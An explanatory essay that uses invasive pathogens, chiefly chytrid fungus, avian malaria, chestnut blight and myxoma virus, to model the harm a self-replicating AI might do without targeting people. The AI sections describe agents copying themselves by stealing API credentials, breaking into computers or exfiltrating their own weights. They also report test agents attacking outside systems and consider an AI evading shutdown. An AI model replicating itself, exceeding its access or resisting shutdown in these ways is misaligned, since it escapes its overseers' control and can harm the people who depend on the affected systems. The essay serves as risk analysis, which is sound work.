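# Harm Without Targeting: Invasive Pathogens as a Model for Self-Replicating AI

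## What the comparison between pathogens and self-replicating AI claims

The amphibian chytrid fungus feeds and multiplies in the skin of frogs, and can kill them as a by-product. An AI system that copied itself from computer to computer, with nobody in control of it, might harm people in much the same way. It would take up machines and electricity that people depend on, and people could suffer badly even if the AI wasn't targeting anyone.

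An early version of this worry is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Boudry traces in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* back at least to Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century. An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the spell that stops it and splits it with an axe. Both halves keep fetching, and the water rises faster. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) describes a similar scenario on the internet, in which programs for cleaning up computer systems gain more and more autonomy, evolve out of control and choke the network without malicious intent.

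In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They argue that doing harm does not require superior intelligence. Their example, given in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is the rabies virus, which is very simple but still manipulates the mammals it infects.

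### Terms

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, such as a gene, a virus, a program or a set of model weights. It may depend on something else's machinery to do the copying, as a virus does. The host is whatever supplies the resources for the copying, and can be an organism, a machine or a person. Virulence is the damage that a pathogen does to its host, though biologists use the word in several ways. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* (Bull and Lauring, 2014) notes that theorists often mean an increased death rate, which is convenient for modelling because dead hosts do not transmit, while experimenters may mean weight loss, a change in behaviour or damage to one organ. A reservoir is another species, or a place in the environment, where a pathogen persists when the host in question becomes rare.

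An AI model consists of numbers set during training, called weights, and copying the model means copying its weights. Running it takes compute (processors, memory and electricity).

A self-replicating AI is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself, or of agents like it, without a person doing so. A file of weights on a second machine does nothing until it is run, so the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, functional replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment. One of the tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also checks whether the copy can do the same task, much as a virus particle matters only if it can infect the next cell.

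The phrase "or of agents like it" covers agents that spread without making exact copies of themselves. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) say an AI population gains a member whenever another system becomes active and can help add more. An agent could add a member by running further agents on stolen API credentials (the keys that let a program use a company's model), installing a freely downloadable model on a hacked computer, smuggling out its own weights, or recruiting an agent that is already running. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes another route, in which an agent copies its personality rather than its weights.

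A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the authority of its developers and operators. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Bengio instead defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. That definition would beg the question in the comparison with pathogens, which has to establish whether an AI beyond human control would do catastrophic harm.

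A self-replicating AI does not have to be rogue. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study in which models copied themselves across machines in a test network, distinguishes between people releasing such an agent on purpose and an agent starting to copy itself on its own initiative. In the first case, the agent is doing what its operator wants, at least at first.

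### Three kinds of harm

Harm can be targeted, instrumental or incidental. A vandal who smashes a shop window does targeted harm if breaking it is his aim. A burglar who smashes it to get at the till does instrumental harm, because the damage is a means to something else, and he leaves the glass alone if he finds the door unlocked. A road crew that cracks it while drilling outside does incidental harm, because the crack is not their aim and doesn't help them do their work.

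A broken window costs the shopkeeper the same whoever breaks it, but how it could have been prevented depends on who did. A burglar would have left the glass alone if there had been an easier way in. A road crew whose drilling breaks the window has no grudge to settle and isn't trying to get in, so someone has to get them to drill differently or somewhere else.

Harm can be incidental even when it is foreseen. A crew that knows its drilling will crack a window and drills anyway still does incidental harm. This matters for AI because a system that can plan may well foresee how its spread will affect people.

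A fungus has no aims or means, so the distinction applies to it only loosely. The closest biological equivalent is whether the damage helps the pathogen spread. Feeding on the frog's skin helps the fungus spread, but the frog's death does not in itself.

Real incidents can come close to the line between incidental and instrumental harm. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated unauthorized attacks on outside systems. The incident became known as the Hugging Face hack, after the AI company they attacked. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that it followed almost the same arc as an attempted takeover, and that it mainly lacked the ambition to take over fully and the step of seeing humans as obstacles. Once an AI sees humans as obstacles, harming them becomes useful to it, and the harm is instrumental. The comparison with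 pathogens is about the harm an AI could do without ever seeing humans that way.

### The basic reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how well an infection spreads by its basic reproduction number, R0: the average number of new infections that one infected host causes where all others are susceptible. Above 1 the infection can take hold, and below 1 it dies out. Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, gives the standard formula, which comes from a model by the epidemiologists Anderson and May:

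R0 = βN / (m + α + γ)

Here β is the transmission rate, N the number of hosts, m the natural death rate, α the virulence (the extra death rate that infection causes) and γ the recovery rate. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains the formula as a rate multiplied by a duration. The numerator is the rate at which one infected host causes new infections. The denominator is the total rate at which an infection ends, so its reciprocal is the average length of an infection.

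Suppose β = 0.002, N = 1,000, m = 0.1, α = 0.9 and γ = 0, with all rates per month. One infected host causes 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 new infections a month. Nobody recovers, and death ends infections at a rate of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 a month, so an infection lasts one month on average. R0 is 2 / 1 = 2, so each case leads to two more while susceptible hosts are plentiful.

Kennedy warns that α is easy to misread. It is a risk of death per unit of time, whereas the share of infected hosts that the disease kills is α / (m + α + γ). Both are 0.9 in the example only because the denominator equals 1. If hosts also recover, at γ = 1, α is still 0.9, but the share that dies of the disease drops to 45% and R0 falls to 1.

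If γ is set back to 0 and the pathogen is milder, with α = 0.4, infections last twice as long and R0 rises to 4. All else equal, killing the host reduces a pathogen's spread. But a pathogen that exploits its host harder may also transmit better, so β may rise along with α. The virulence trade-off is the hypothesis that pathogens gain transmission this way but have less time to spread because the host dies sooner.

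The host's death enters this formula only because a dead host stops passing the infection on. The formula has no term for harm to anyone else, so a pathogen that ruined the lives of its host's neighbours, without infecting them or changing how the host met others, would have the same R0 as one that left them unharmed.

Researchers have begun to apply this arithmetic to AI. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats rogue behaviour as an infection that passes between AI sessions when one hands material to another. A large cascade becomes possible when R0 is above 1. Crawley and Tanaka model populations of agents. In their simplest case, each agent adds new ones at some average rate, a fixed fraction drops out in each period, and the population grows if additions outpace losses, which is equivalent to R0 > 1. Agents drop out because they exhaust their compute budgets or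 lose access to resources, or because someone detects them or shuts them down. Harm to people is not among these causes, but it could lead to losses indirectly if the people harmed look for its source.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the comparison is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A replicator spreads by consuming something.
2. That consumption can damage others, either because the replicator consumes them or because they need the same thing.
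3. None of this requires hostility, or any notion of who suffers the damage.
4. So an AI that spreads could do grave harm without aiming at people.

For pathogens, the first two steps are nearly a single step. *Coevolution of Age-Structured Tolerance and Virulence* describes the usual modelling assumption that a pathogen must harvest host cells to grow and transmit, which damages the host. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* also treats some damage from replication inside the host as inevitable.

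The first step requires only that an AI consume resources, and a running model uses processors and electricity whatever it does or doesn't want. One could object that an AI has no hunger, doesn't compete for food or territory, and produces nothing without a prompt, but a virus has no appetite either. The objection has more force against the idea that an AI would start copying itself unprompted, though a person could also start the copying by releasing one on purpose.

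The second step, from spread to harm, needs the most support. A fungus directly damages the frog it feeds on, whereas an AI that occupies a computer first harms whoever wanted to use the computer, and further events have to connect that to anyone's health or life. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists excessive use of resources and disruption of critical services among the dangers of self-replication, so such a connection is not far-fetched, but someone still has to specify the events in between. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research makes the much stronger claim that an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert what people need to survive, because AI systems and humanity share resources. That follows only if the replicator keeps growing until it reaches those resources, which it won't do if its R0 stays below 1 or if it runs out of machines it can break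 into first.

The conclusion is also narrower than some other worries about replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies autonomous replication as an existential risk because it could cause humans to lose control permanently. Someone could accept that and still doubt the argument from pathogens, which depends on the spread itself causing the damage.

### Three ways in which AI may be different

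One possible objection to the comparison is that pathogens live on bodies, while AI runs on compute. The frog is both the fungus's resource and its victim, but the resource a self-replicating AI uses is separate from the people it might harm. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype AI virus that infects "hosts", which are computers, and uses their graphics processors to run its own model and work out how to infect more. This separation could make people safer, because the AI doesn't feed on them, or less safe, because its spread doesn't depend on keeping them alive.

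Unlike a fungus, an AI can also plan and adapt. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that evolving AI could pass on traits it acquires and improve itself by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations. Planning could make incidental harm less likely if the AI foresees the harm and avoids it, or more likely if it foresees people's attempts to switch it off and evades them.

Whether an AI would face a virulence trade-off depends heavily on whether it needs living people in order to spread. In the formula, damage to the host, α, is in the denominator, so it lowers R0. If the host is a computer, α would have to stand for something like the rate at which the AI's own activity gets its machines crashed or disconnected, and it is an open question whether hurting people would raise that rate. If the AI did need living people in order to spread, something like the ordinary trade-off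 might well apply.

### What an analogy can show

The chytrid fungus has no intelligence or ill will, yet it destroys frogs. This shows that a replicator can do terrible harm without hating or outthinking its victims. To apply this conclusion to AI, one has to check that the features that make the fungus harmful have counterparts in the AI.

The comparison cannot provide a probability of harm, because the choice of pathogen alone could raise or lower the estimate. Bull and Lauring point out that many common and highly transmissible human viruses kill only between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the people who fall ill with them. Someone who compared AI to one of these viruses would be fairly unworried, and their comparison would be no worse than one to a deadlier pathogen.

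The mathematical versions do not close the gap either. Crawley and Tanaka say their model is meant to provide a common framework for discussion, not precise predictions about real AI populations. When the AI company Anthropic warned in October 2026 that self-replicating AI could spread across the internet, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told reporters that nobody yet knows how likely this is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the company's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Facts about frogs cannot settle that disagreement because it depends on how often AI systems try to copy themselves, how often the copies work, and how quickly people find them and shut them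 down.

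## How invasive pathogens destroy hosts they do not target

### Chytrid fungus in frogs

The amphibian chytrid fungus (*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*) originated on the Korean peninsula, and the trade in live amphibians carried it around the world over the last century. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) estimates that it has driven more than 70 species extinct and endangered about 500, more than any other pathogen of vertebrates. Frogs disappeared even from pristine, protected forests, and for years biologists could not agree why.

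An infection starts when a zoospore, a microscopic spore that swims with a tail, settles in the outer layers of a frog's skin. It absorbs its tail, puts out root-like threads and grows into a container full of new zoospores, which leave through a tube and swim off to infect the same frog again or another one (Voyles, 2009, *Virulence and pathogenesis of chytridiomycosis*). None of these stages requires the frog to die, but Voyles found the heaviest infections in the sickest frogs, which suggests that the damage increases as the fungus reproduces.

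It was unclear how a skin infection could kill a frog, because skin fungi rarely kill vertebrates and the dead frogs' internal organs showed no consistent damage under the microscope. One hypothesis was that the fungus produces a toxin, and the other was that it stops the skin from regulating the frog's salts. A frog's body fluids are saltier than pond water, so the frog would gradually lose its salts if its skin stopped pumping sodium inwards.

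Voyles first looked for such a loss during an outbreak among captive green tree frogs. Seven frogs became severely ill, three carried the fungus but looked healthy, and two stayed uninfected. Blood sodium averaged 74 millimoles per litre in the severely ill frogs and 103 in the others, and potassium averaged 1.5 against 2.7. Taking up water can also lower salt concentrations by diluting the blood, but it would have lowered the share of red cells and the concentration of protein too. Neither fell, so the frogs were losing salt. The infected frogs that looked healthy had normal salt levels, so carrying the fungus is not enough to cause the loss.

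Voyles and colleagues then infected frogs deliberately. They measured the electric current that salts carried across pieces of the frogs' skin and recorded heartbeats with implanted transmitters. *Pathogenesis of Chytridiomycosis, a Cause of Catastrophic Amphibian Declines* (2009) reports that in diseased frogs, salt transport across the skin fell by more than half, blood potassium by about 50% and blood sodium by about 20%, and then the heart stopped. Heart muscle needs sodium and potassium to conduct the signals that make it contract, so the salt loss is a plausible cause of the cardiac arrest.

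The researchers also tried replacing the frogs' lost salts. Akst's *Frog fungus disrupts skin function* reports that frogs that could no longer turn over when placed on their backs were soon climbing the walls of their containers and jumping to avoid capture. They lived 20 hours longer than untreated frogs, but all of them died, which Voyles attributed to the skin damage that the treatment had not addressed.

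The fungus can persist after the frogs die out because it has other places to live. Tadpoles carry it in their mouthparts, and *Over-Wintering Tadpoles of Mixophyes fasciolatus Act as Reservoir Host for Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* describes a species whose tadpoles carry the infection through the winter in the water. Some adult frogs carry the fungus without falling ill. *Reservoir frogs*, a study of robber frogs on the Caribbean islands of Dominica and Montserrat, points out that such species can keep exposing susceptible species to it. *Assessing host extinction risk following exposure to Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Louca, Lampo and Doebeli, 2014) adds crayfish, water birds and free-swimming zoospores to the possible reservoirs.

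### Avian malaria in Hawaiian honeycreepers

Hawaii had no mosquitoes until ships brought them, as early as 1826. The mosquitoes could then spread avian malaria once its single-celled parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, reached the islands, probably in imported birds. According to McCallum and colleagues, at least 12 species of Hawaiian land birds disappeared around the turn of the twentieth century, when biologists also first detected the parasite there. Many were honeycreepers, a group of finches that live only in Hawaii.

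A mosquito injects the parasite when it bites. The parasite multiplies in the bird's organs, then enters the red blood cells, multiplies again and bursts them. Some of the parasites in the blood develop into forms that can infect the next mosquito, so multiplying in the blood helps the parasite reach other birds. It also destroys the cells that carry the bird's oxygen, and a severe infection kills the bird through anaemia. In *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021) trace the virulence trade-off to the fact that replication inside the host both helps a pathogen spread and harms the host.

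In a 1995 experiment, Carter Atkinson and colleagues let mosquitoes carrying the parasite bite young ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet Hawaiian honeycreeper. Of the birds bitten once, 90% died, as did all of those bitten several times. The researchers also exposed nutmeg mannikins, an Asian songbird introduced to Hawaii, but none became infected.

This is good evidence that malaria can wipe out a population of ʻiʻiwi, but weaker evidence about the extinct species, which nobody can test. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, point out that nobody observed the supposed first outbreaks, which they date to the early nineteenth century, soon after the mosquito arrived, rather than around 1900. The best clue is that several species survive only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for malaria to spread. But the same mosquito also carries avian pox, which would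 leave a similar pattern, and the birds have lost forest and face introduced competitors.

Birds that survive the first weeks of malaria usually stay infected at a low level, and mosquitoes can pick up the parasite from them. Two other honeycreepers, the ʻapapane and the ʻamakihi, survive infection more often than the ʻiʻiwi does and help keep the parasite in circulation. The parasite can therefore stay common in a forest where the ʻiʻiwi has become rare.

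### Chestnut blight

The American chestnut was one of the most common trees in eastern United States forests when a fungus from East Asia, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, arrived on imported chestnut trees. In 1904, a forester at the Bronx Zoo noticed that the chestnuts there were dying. The fungus killed three to four billion trees over roughly the next half-century.

The fungus gets in through cracks and wounds in the bark. It releases acid that kills the living tissue underneath, and it feeds on the dead tissue. The dead patch, or canker, widens until it encircles the trunk. This cuts the connection between the roots and the crown, and everything above the canker dies.

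Unlike the chytrid fungus, which grows in the living skin of frogs, the blight fungus has to kill bark to eat it. It doesn't need to kill the tree, though, because a canker covering only half the trunk would also produce spores. It loses little when the tree does die, because it can keep producing spores on dead bark.

The roots usually survive because microbes in the soil suppress the fungus. They send up new sprouts, but the blight infects these too, and most die back before they are old enough to produce nuts. Millions of sprouts are alive today, but the species hardly reproduces and no longer feeds the animals that depended on its nuts. Biologists call this functional extinction. The fungus persists on the sprouts, on dead wood and on several kinds of oak, which it seldom kills.

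### Why most outbreaks stop before the host is gone

Most pathogens do not finish off a host species, and the arithmetic of R0 gives one reason. In the earlier example, R0 was 2 with 1,000 healthy hosts. If nothing else changes, it rises and falls in proportion to their number, N, so:

R0 = N / 500

With fewer than 500 healthy hosts, R0 is below 1 and the infection dies out. This density threshold exists because an infected animal meets fewer healthy ones when fewer are around.

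The deaths continue past 500 because animals already infected at that point go on infecting others for a while. If the outbreak is fast enough that births and other causes of death can be ignored, about 200 of the 1,000 hosts escape infection. The pathogen then dies out, and the survivors produce the next generation.

*Elevation, Temperature, and Aquatic Connectivity All Influence the Infection Dynamics*, a study of chytrid in adult frogs, calls such declines "typically self-limiting" for this reason. In *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005), de Castro and Bolker write that in the simplest models the parasite always goes extinct before its host. But those models assume that the parasite lives on only one host species and that transmission falls as the host becomes rarer. They also leave out chance, which can kill the last few animals of a small population whatever the average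 rates are.

### How a reservoir removes the threshold

Now suppose that a second species lives in the same place, carries the infection without falling ill and keeps passing it on. Start with 500 healthy hosts of the vulnerable species, the number at which each case in the first example caused only one more. The rates are now per year, as for a longer-lived animal. Healthy hosts breed at a rate of 0.3 and die of other causes at 0.1. They catch the infection from the reservoir at a rate of 0.5, however few of them are left. Infected hosts do not breed or recover. If S is the number of healthy hosts, it changes at the rate:

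dS/dt = (0.3 − 0.1 − 0.5) × S = −0.3 × S

After t years, the number left is:

S(t) = 500 × e^(−0.3t)

The population halves about every 2.3 years. It drops to 50 after nearly eight years, and it reaches a single animal when t = ln(500) / 0.3, which is about 21 years. (The formula never quite gets to zero, but a real population of one has no future.)

Unlike in the first example, the infection rate of 0.5 never falls, because the infection comes from the other species, which is doing fine. The pathogen loses a few hosts as the vulnerable species disappears, but it doesn't depend on them.

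A reservoir alone does not guarantee extinction. The number of healthy hosts falls only if they catch the infection at a rate above 0.2 a year, the surplus of births over other deaths. If the reservoir infected them at 0.1 a year instead of 0.5, their number would grow by about 10% a year. How quickly infected animals die does not affect this calculation, because they have already stopped breeding. An infection that only sterilized its hosts would eliminate the population just as surely, though the last infected animals would live longer.

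### When disease can drive a species extinct

De Castro and Bolker compared the theoretical routes to extinction with published cases and found that small populations and reservoirs were the factors cited most often. In a small population, chance events can kill the last animals or leave survivors that never find a mate. MacPhee and Greenwood estimate that the smallest viable population is roughly 50 to 500 individuals. They think it very unlikely that a single outbreak would reduce a widespread species below that level. More plausibly, outbreaks return year after year from a reservoir and shrink the population, and something unrelated, such as a change in the climate, then drives the species extinct.

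A pathogen's reservoir can be a place as well as an animal. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease of hibernating bats, has wiped out bats locally and regionally in North America since biologists first detected it there in 2006. The fungus can survive in caves without bats, so even after a cave has lost most of its bats, the fungus can still infect the few that return.

Extinction is also possible without a reservoir if transmission does not fall with density. This can happen with sexually transmitted infections, because animals seek out mates even when few are around, and with diseases that insects carry. A constant number of contacts then replaces βN in the R0 formula. If an infected animal stays infectious for one month and makes two infectious contacts in that time, R0 is 2 whether it has 1,000 neighbours or 20, so there is no threshold.

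A contagious cancer has spread among Tasmanian devils, which seem to pass it on by biting. The tumour cells themselves are the infection. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* notes that devils bite each other mainly in connection with sex, so the disease might behave like a sexually transmitted one and could in principle exterminate its only host. It has not done so, and McCallum and colleagues report that devils can mount an immune response to the tumour and that genes related to resistance have evolved rapidly in their populations.

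Another condition is that the hosts have not evolved resistance. The fungus killing North American bats appears to have lived alongside European bats for millennia. Asian chestnuts, which evolved with the blight fungus, mostly survive it. The ʻiʻiwi and the American chestnut had no such history. Islands often combine this problem with others. McCallum and colleagues explain that island populations tend to be small, that isolation has spared them many pathogens, and that newcomers can bring in both a disease and a reservoir for it.

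Hosts can evolve resistance after a pathogen arrives, but they have to do it in time. If a resistance gene cut the infection rate in the reservoir example from 0.5 to 0.15 a year, the animals carrying it would increase by about 5% a year instead of declining by a quarter. The gene would have to be present in the population, and spread, before the 21 years were up. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* simulates whether hosts adapt before they go extinct. In its simulations, extinction is generally more likely when the hosts cannot adapt, and when infection also comes from a reservoir. A gene that helps hosts tolerate the infection is generally more likely to save them than one that makes them resist it.

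The chytrid fungus meets several of these conditions. Valenzuela Sanchez (2017) attributes its devastating effects largely to its many reservoirs, an infective stage that lives outside the host, and its arrival among amphibians that had never encountered it. Even so, McCallum and colleagues see some signs of recovery among the affected frogs.

### How often it has happened

In 2006, Smith, Sax and Lafferty reviewed the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of threatened and extinct species. According to McCallum and colleagues, Smith's team could attribute only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions (just under 4%) to infectious disease, even counting cases in which disease was only one of several causes. The team also found 223 critically endangered species that were supposedly threatened by disease, but MacPhee and Greenwood report that there was no conclusive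 evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. About three quarters of the critically endangered species under threat from disease were amphibians. Of the 18 birds whose loss researchers had linked to disease, 16 were Hawaiian.

The later estimate of more than 70 species for chytrid alone is over twice the whole list of 31. The two numbers are hard to compare because the list depends on what the Red List recorded at the time, while the estimate is an assessment of one disease. MacPhee and Greenwood say that perhaps as many as 120 amphibian species have died out in recent decades, but that the number lost to disease is uncertain because habitat loss, pollution and other pressures also affected them.

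Unambiguous cases of an infection driving a species extinct are rare. One is the Polynesian land snail *Partula turgida*, whose last known individuals died of a parasitic infection at London Zoo. But an introduced predatory snail had already wiped out the wild population, so the parasite killed only a remnant that might have died out anyway.

Two native rat species of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, are a better example. Black rats came ashore from ships in 1899, and by 1908 both native species seemed to be gone. People on the island at the time saw sick rats wandering about in daylight, which healthy rats did not do. A century later, researchers tested museum specimens for DNA from a blood parasite common in black rats. They found it in one native species, but only in animals collected after the black rats arrived. Their specimens of the other species all predated that arrival, so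 its infection is an inference. Because both species are extinct, researchers cannot test whether the parasite would kill them.

A pathogen found in a dying population may have had little to do with the decline. But McCallum and colleagues think the records understate the role of disease, because pathogens are easy to miss and few people were looking for them. Unlike Christmas Island, almost all historical cases lack specimens from both before and after the pathogen's arrival.

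A disease can also destroy a species it does not infect. A wasting disease killed eelgrass on both sides of the Atlantic, and the eelgrass limpet, a small snail that lived on the eelgrass, died out. Of these cases, the limpet's most resembles that of people harmed by an AI that runs on computers, because the limpet was not the host but needed what the pathogen was consuming.

As a claim about how often extinction happens, the saying that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts fits the 2006 count, even allowing for a good deal of underreporting. It holds up best for parasites with a single host species. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* reports no known case in which such a pathogen drove its host entirely to extinction. This doesn't mean that a pathogen will spare any particular species it infects. The chytrid fungus needs some amphibians or other suitable hosts, but not every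 species of frog, and it has apparently exterminated dozens of them.

Even single-host parasites may have exterminated their hosts more often than the record shows. A parasite that wiped out its only host would normally have died out too, and biologists would have had trouble finding any trace of it.

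## Why killing the host usually costs a pathogen, and when it does not

For much of the twentieth century, biologists expected parasites to evolve towards harmlessness. They reasoned that a parasite that kills its host loses its habitat, so the parasites that lasted would be those that did little damage. A deadly disease was therefore seen as a sign that the parasite had only recently begun to infect that host. Biologists usually credit this idea to the pathologist Theobald Smith, though *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* notes that his theory was more complex than the version people remember.

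Many diseases fit the belief that pathogens become milder the longer they infect a host species. *The evolution and maintenance of virulence in microparasites* (Levin, 1996) cites Lyme disease and Legionnaires' disease, which are caused by organisms with no long history in humans. But malaria and tuberculosis have infected people for a very long time and still kill them. Levin complains that the belief is hard to test because one can always reply that it hasn't been long enough.

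The belief also lacked a mechanism. If a mild strain and a harsher one circulate in the same population, and each host with the harsher strain infects more others before dying than a host with the mild strain does, the harsher strain will become more common, even if both eventually run out of hosts.

In 1982 Anderson and May proposed the virulence trade-off to explain data on a rabbit disease. The biologist Paul Ewald developed a similar idea a year later.

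### Deriving the optimum

If virulence (α) could change while everything else in the formula R0 = βN / (m + α + γ) stayed the same, R0 would be highest at α = 0, which is the old belief in mathematical form. Suppose instead that the transmission rate, β, rises with the square root of α, where c is a constant:

β = c√α

R0 = cN√α / (m + γ + α)

At the peak, the derivative of R0 with respect to α is zero, which requires:

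(m + γ + α) / (2√α) = √α

Multiplying both sides by 2√α gives m + γ + α = 2α, so:

α = m + γ

R0 therefore peaks when the disease kills infected hosts at the same rate as recovery and other causes of death combined end infections. Half of all infected hosts then die of the disease, so an "intermediate" optimum can still be terrible for the host.

Now suppose that β rises in direct proportion to α, so that β = cα. Then:

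R0 = cNα / (m + γ + α)

In this case R0 has no peak, because it keeps rising towards a ceiling of cN as virulence (α) increases. Selection would therefore favour ever greater harm until something outside the formula stopped it.

The table compares the two curves for m + γ = 1 per month and cN = 4.

| Virulence α (per month) | Average length of infection (months) | New infections per month, β = c√α | R0, β = c√α | New infections per month, β = cα | R0, β = cα |
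|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 | 36 | 3.6 |

Raising α from 1 to 4 shortens the average infection from 0.5 months to 0.2, a factor of 2.5. The transmission rate only doubles on the square-root curve, so each infection causes fewer new ones, but it quadruples on the straight line, so each infection causes more. Higher virulence increases spread everywhere on the straight line because recovery and other deaths would have ended some infections anyway, so quadrupling α always shortens infections by less than a factor of four. For the same reason, higher virulence also increases spread at the low end of the square-root curve, where few infections end because the disease kills the host.

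The optimum also depends on how long the host would otherwise have lived. The best α rises with m, because a pathogen loses little by killing a host that would probably have died soon anyway. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports several experiments in which parasites evolved to be more virulent when researchers cut their hosts' lives short. But in another experiment, researchers replaced 80% of the hosts and virulence fell. Theorists later explained this by reduced competition between strains inside each host.

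### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

The classic test began in 1950, when scientists released the myxoma virus in Australia to control European rabbits. The virus is fairly harmless in its original American hosts, but the released strain killed up to 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected, usually in under two weeks. Within months it had killed at least tens of millions. Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus on their mouthparts after probing the swollen skin of an infected rabbit.

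Researchers then collected virus from the field for decades and injected each sample into a small group of laboratory rabbits, usually five or six. These rabbits had not evolved alongside the virus, so they served as a fixed standard. If a later sample killed fewer of them, the virus had changed. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes the researchers' five grades of virulence. Grade 1 killed nearly every rabbit within about 13 days, while grade 5 killed fewer than half.

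Grade 1 soon became rare. From 1951 to 1980 most samples were grade 3, with a fatality rate of 60% to 95% and an average survival time of 17 to 28 days, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022). The extra days gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus.

Separate experiments measured how many mosquitoes passed the virus on after feeding on infected rabbits. Grade 4, which kills 50% to 70% of rabbits, spread best. Grade 1 quickly reached high levels in the skin, but the rabbits soon died. Grade 5 spread poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems soon brought it under control. Transmission therefore peaked at intermediate virulence, as the square-root curve predicts, though mild strains spread less partly because rabbits recover faster (a higher γ), not only because β is lower. Levin considered myxoma the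 most compelling evidence for the trade-off because researchers had measured transmission directly instead of inferring it from the outbreak.

Grade 4 spread best in the laboratory, but grade 3 predominated in the field, and the reason for this is less clear. Kerr and colleagues suggest that wild rabbits were already evolving resistance, which would have favoured a more virulent virus. The virus didn't stay at grade 3. Some samples from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had, apparently by making their immune systems collapse. Kerr and colleagues tested five samples from 2012 in fully susceptible rabbits, and three of the samples killed every animal. They caution that the modern disease differs too much for its grades to be compared directly with the old ones.

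The milder virus still devastated the rabbits. By one estimate, Australia's farming areas had perhaps 5% as many rabbits in the early 1990s as before the release.

### Two parasites that have to kill

Some parasites release their spores only when the host dies. These obligate killers cannot evolve to leave the host alive, but the timing of its death still matters, because a host that dies early has had less time to fill with spores.

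*The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* (Ben-Ami, 2017) measured how spore counts varied with host lifespan in 938 water fleas infected with the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*. Ben-Ami gave the fleas the parasite in several strains, doses and mixtures, recorded how long each flea lived, then crushed it and counted the spores. Fleas that died early contained few or none. The count rose to a peak at an intermediate time of death and then levelled off or dipped slightly, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts. But it then rose again, and the fleas that lived longest contained the most spores.

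On those numbers, selection should favour killing late, though a parasite that waits may lose everything if a predator eats the flea first. The bacterium also castrates its host, so even a long-lived flea is harmed in a way that a measure of virulence based on time of death misses.

A second experiment went much worse for the hosts. *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution* (Rafaluk, Gildenhard and colleagues, 2015) describes flour beetles that lived with a single-celled parasite, *Paranosema whitei*, whose spores survive for a long time in flour. The researchers started seven populations at each of three doses: 100, 1,000 and 10,000 spores per gram of flour. About every four weeks, they moved up to 100 of the young beetles to the next round, along with most of the old flour and any spores in it.

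All 21 populations died out. Those on the highest dose had no adults left by the third transfer, those on the middle dose by the fourth, and those on the lowest by the fifth. By then, whatever the starting dose, the flour contained about a million spores per gram, enough to kill most larvae.

To find out whether the parasite had also changed, Rafaluk and colleagues exposed fresh larvae to equal doses of the original spores and of spores from the dying populations. All the samples from the low-dose populations killed more larvae than the original spores did, but the difference was significant for only four of them, and only towards the end of the test. The samples from the middle-dose populations gave mixed results. The more virulent samples did not produce fewer spores per larva, so the researchers found no sign of a trade-off between virulence and spore production. In their mathematical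 model, virulence keeps rising when there is no such trade-off.

The spore counts are weak evidence because they came from only five evolved samples and the original, with three larvae for each. The researchers could easily have missed a modest trade-off. They also added fresh flour containing the original spores at each transfer, so the beetles would have faced some infection even if the parasite in their tube had been dying out.

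In earlier experiments by Bérénos and colleagues with the same beetle and parasite, virulence fell instead. Bérénos's team passed on spores only from larvae collected 35 to 50 days after the eggs were laid and discarded any spores that had escaped into the flour, so a parasite gained nothing by killing early. Rafaluk and colleagues kept the old flour, so spores from early deaths could infect the next generation.

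### How well the hypothesis holds up

In 2003 the biologists Dieter Ebert and James Bull questioned whether the trade-off model deserved its central place in the field. There is little direct evidence for the model, despite its influence. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* also reports the reply, credited partly to a 2009 review by Samuel Alizon and colleagues, that the right experiments are very hard to do, so a lack of evidence may not mean a lack of trade-offs. Few experiments measure the death, transmission and recovery rates in the formula.

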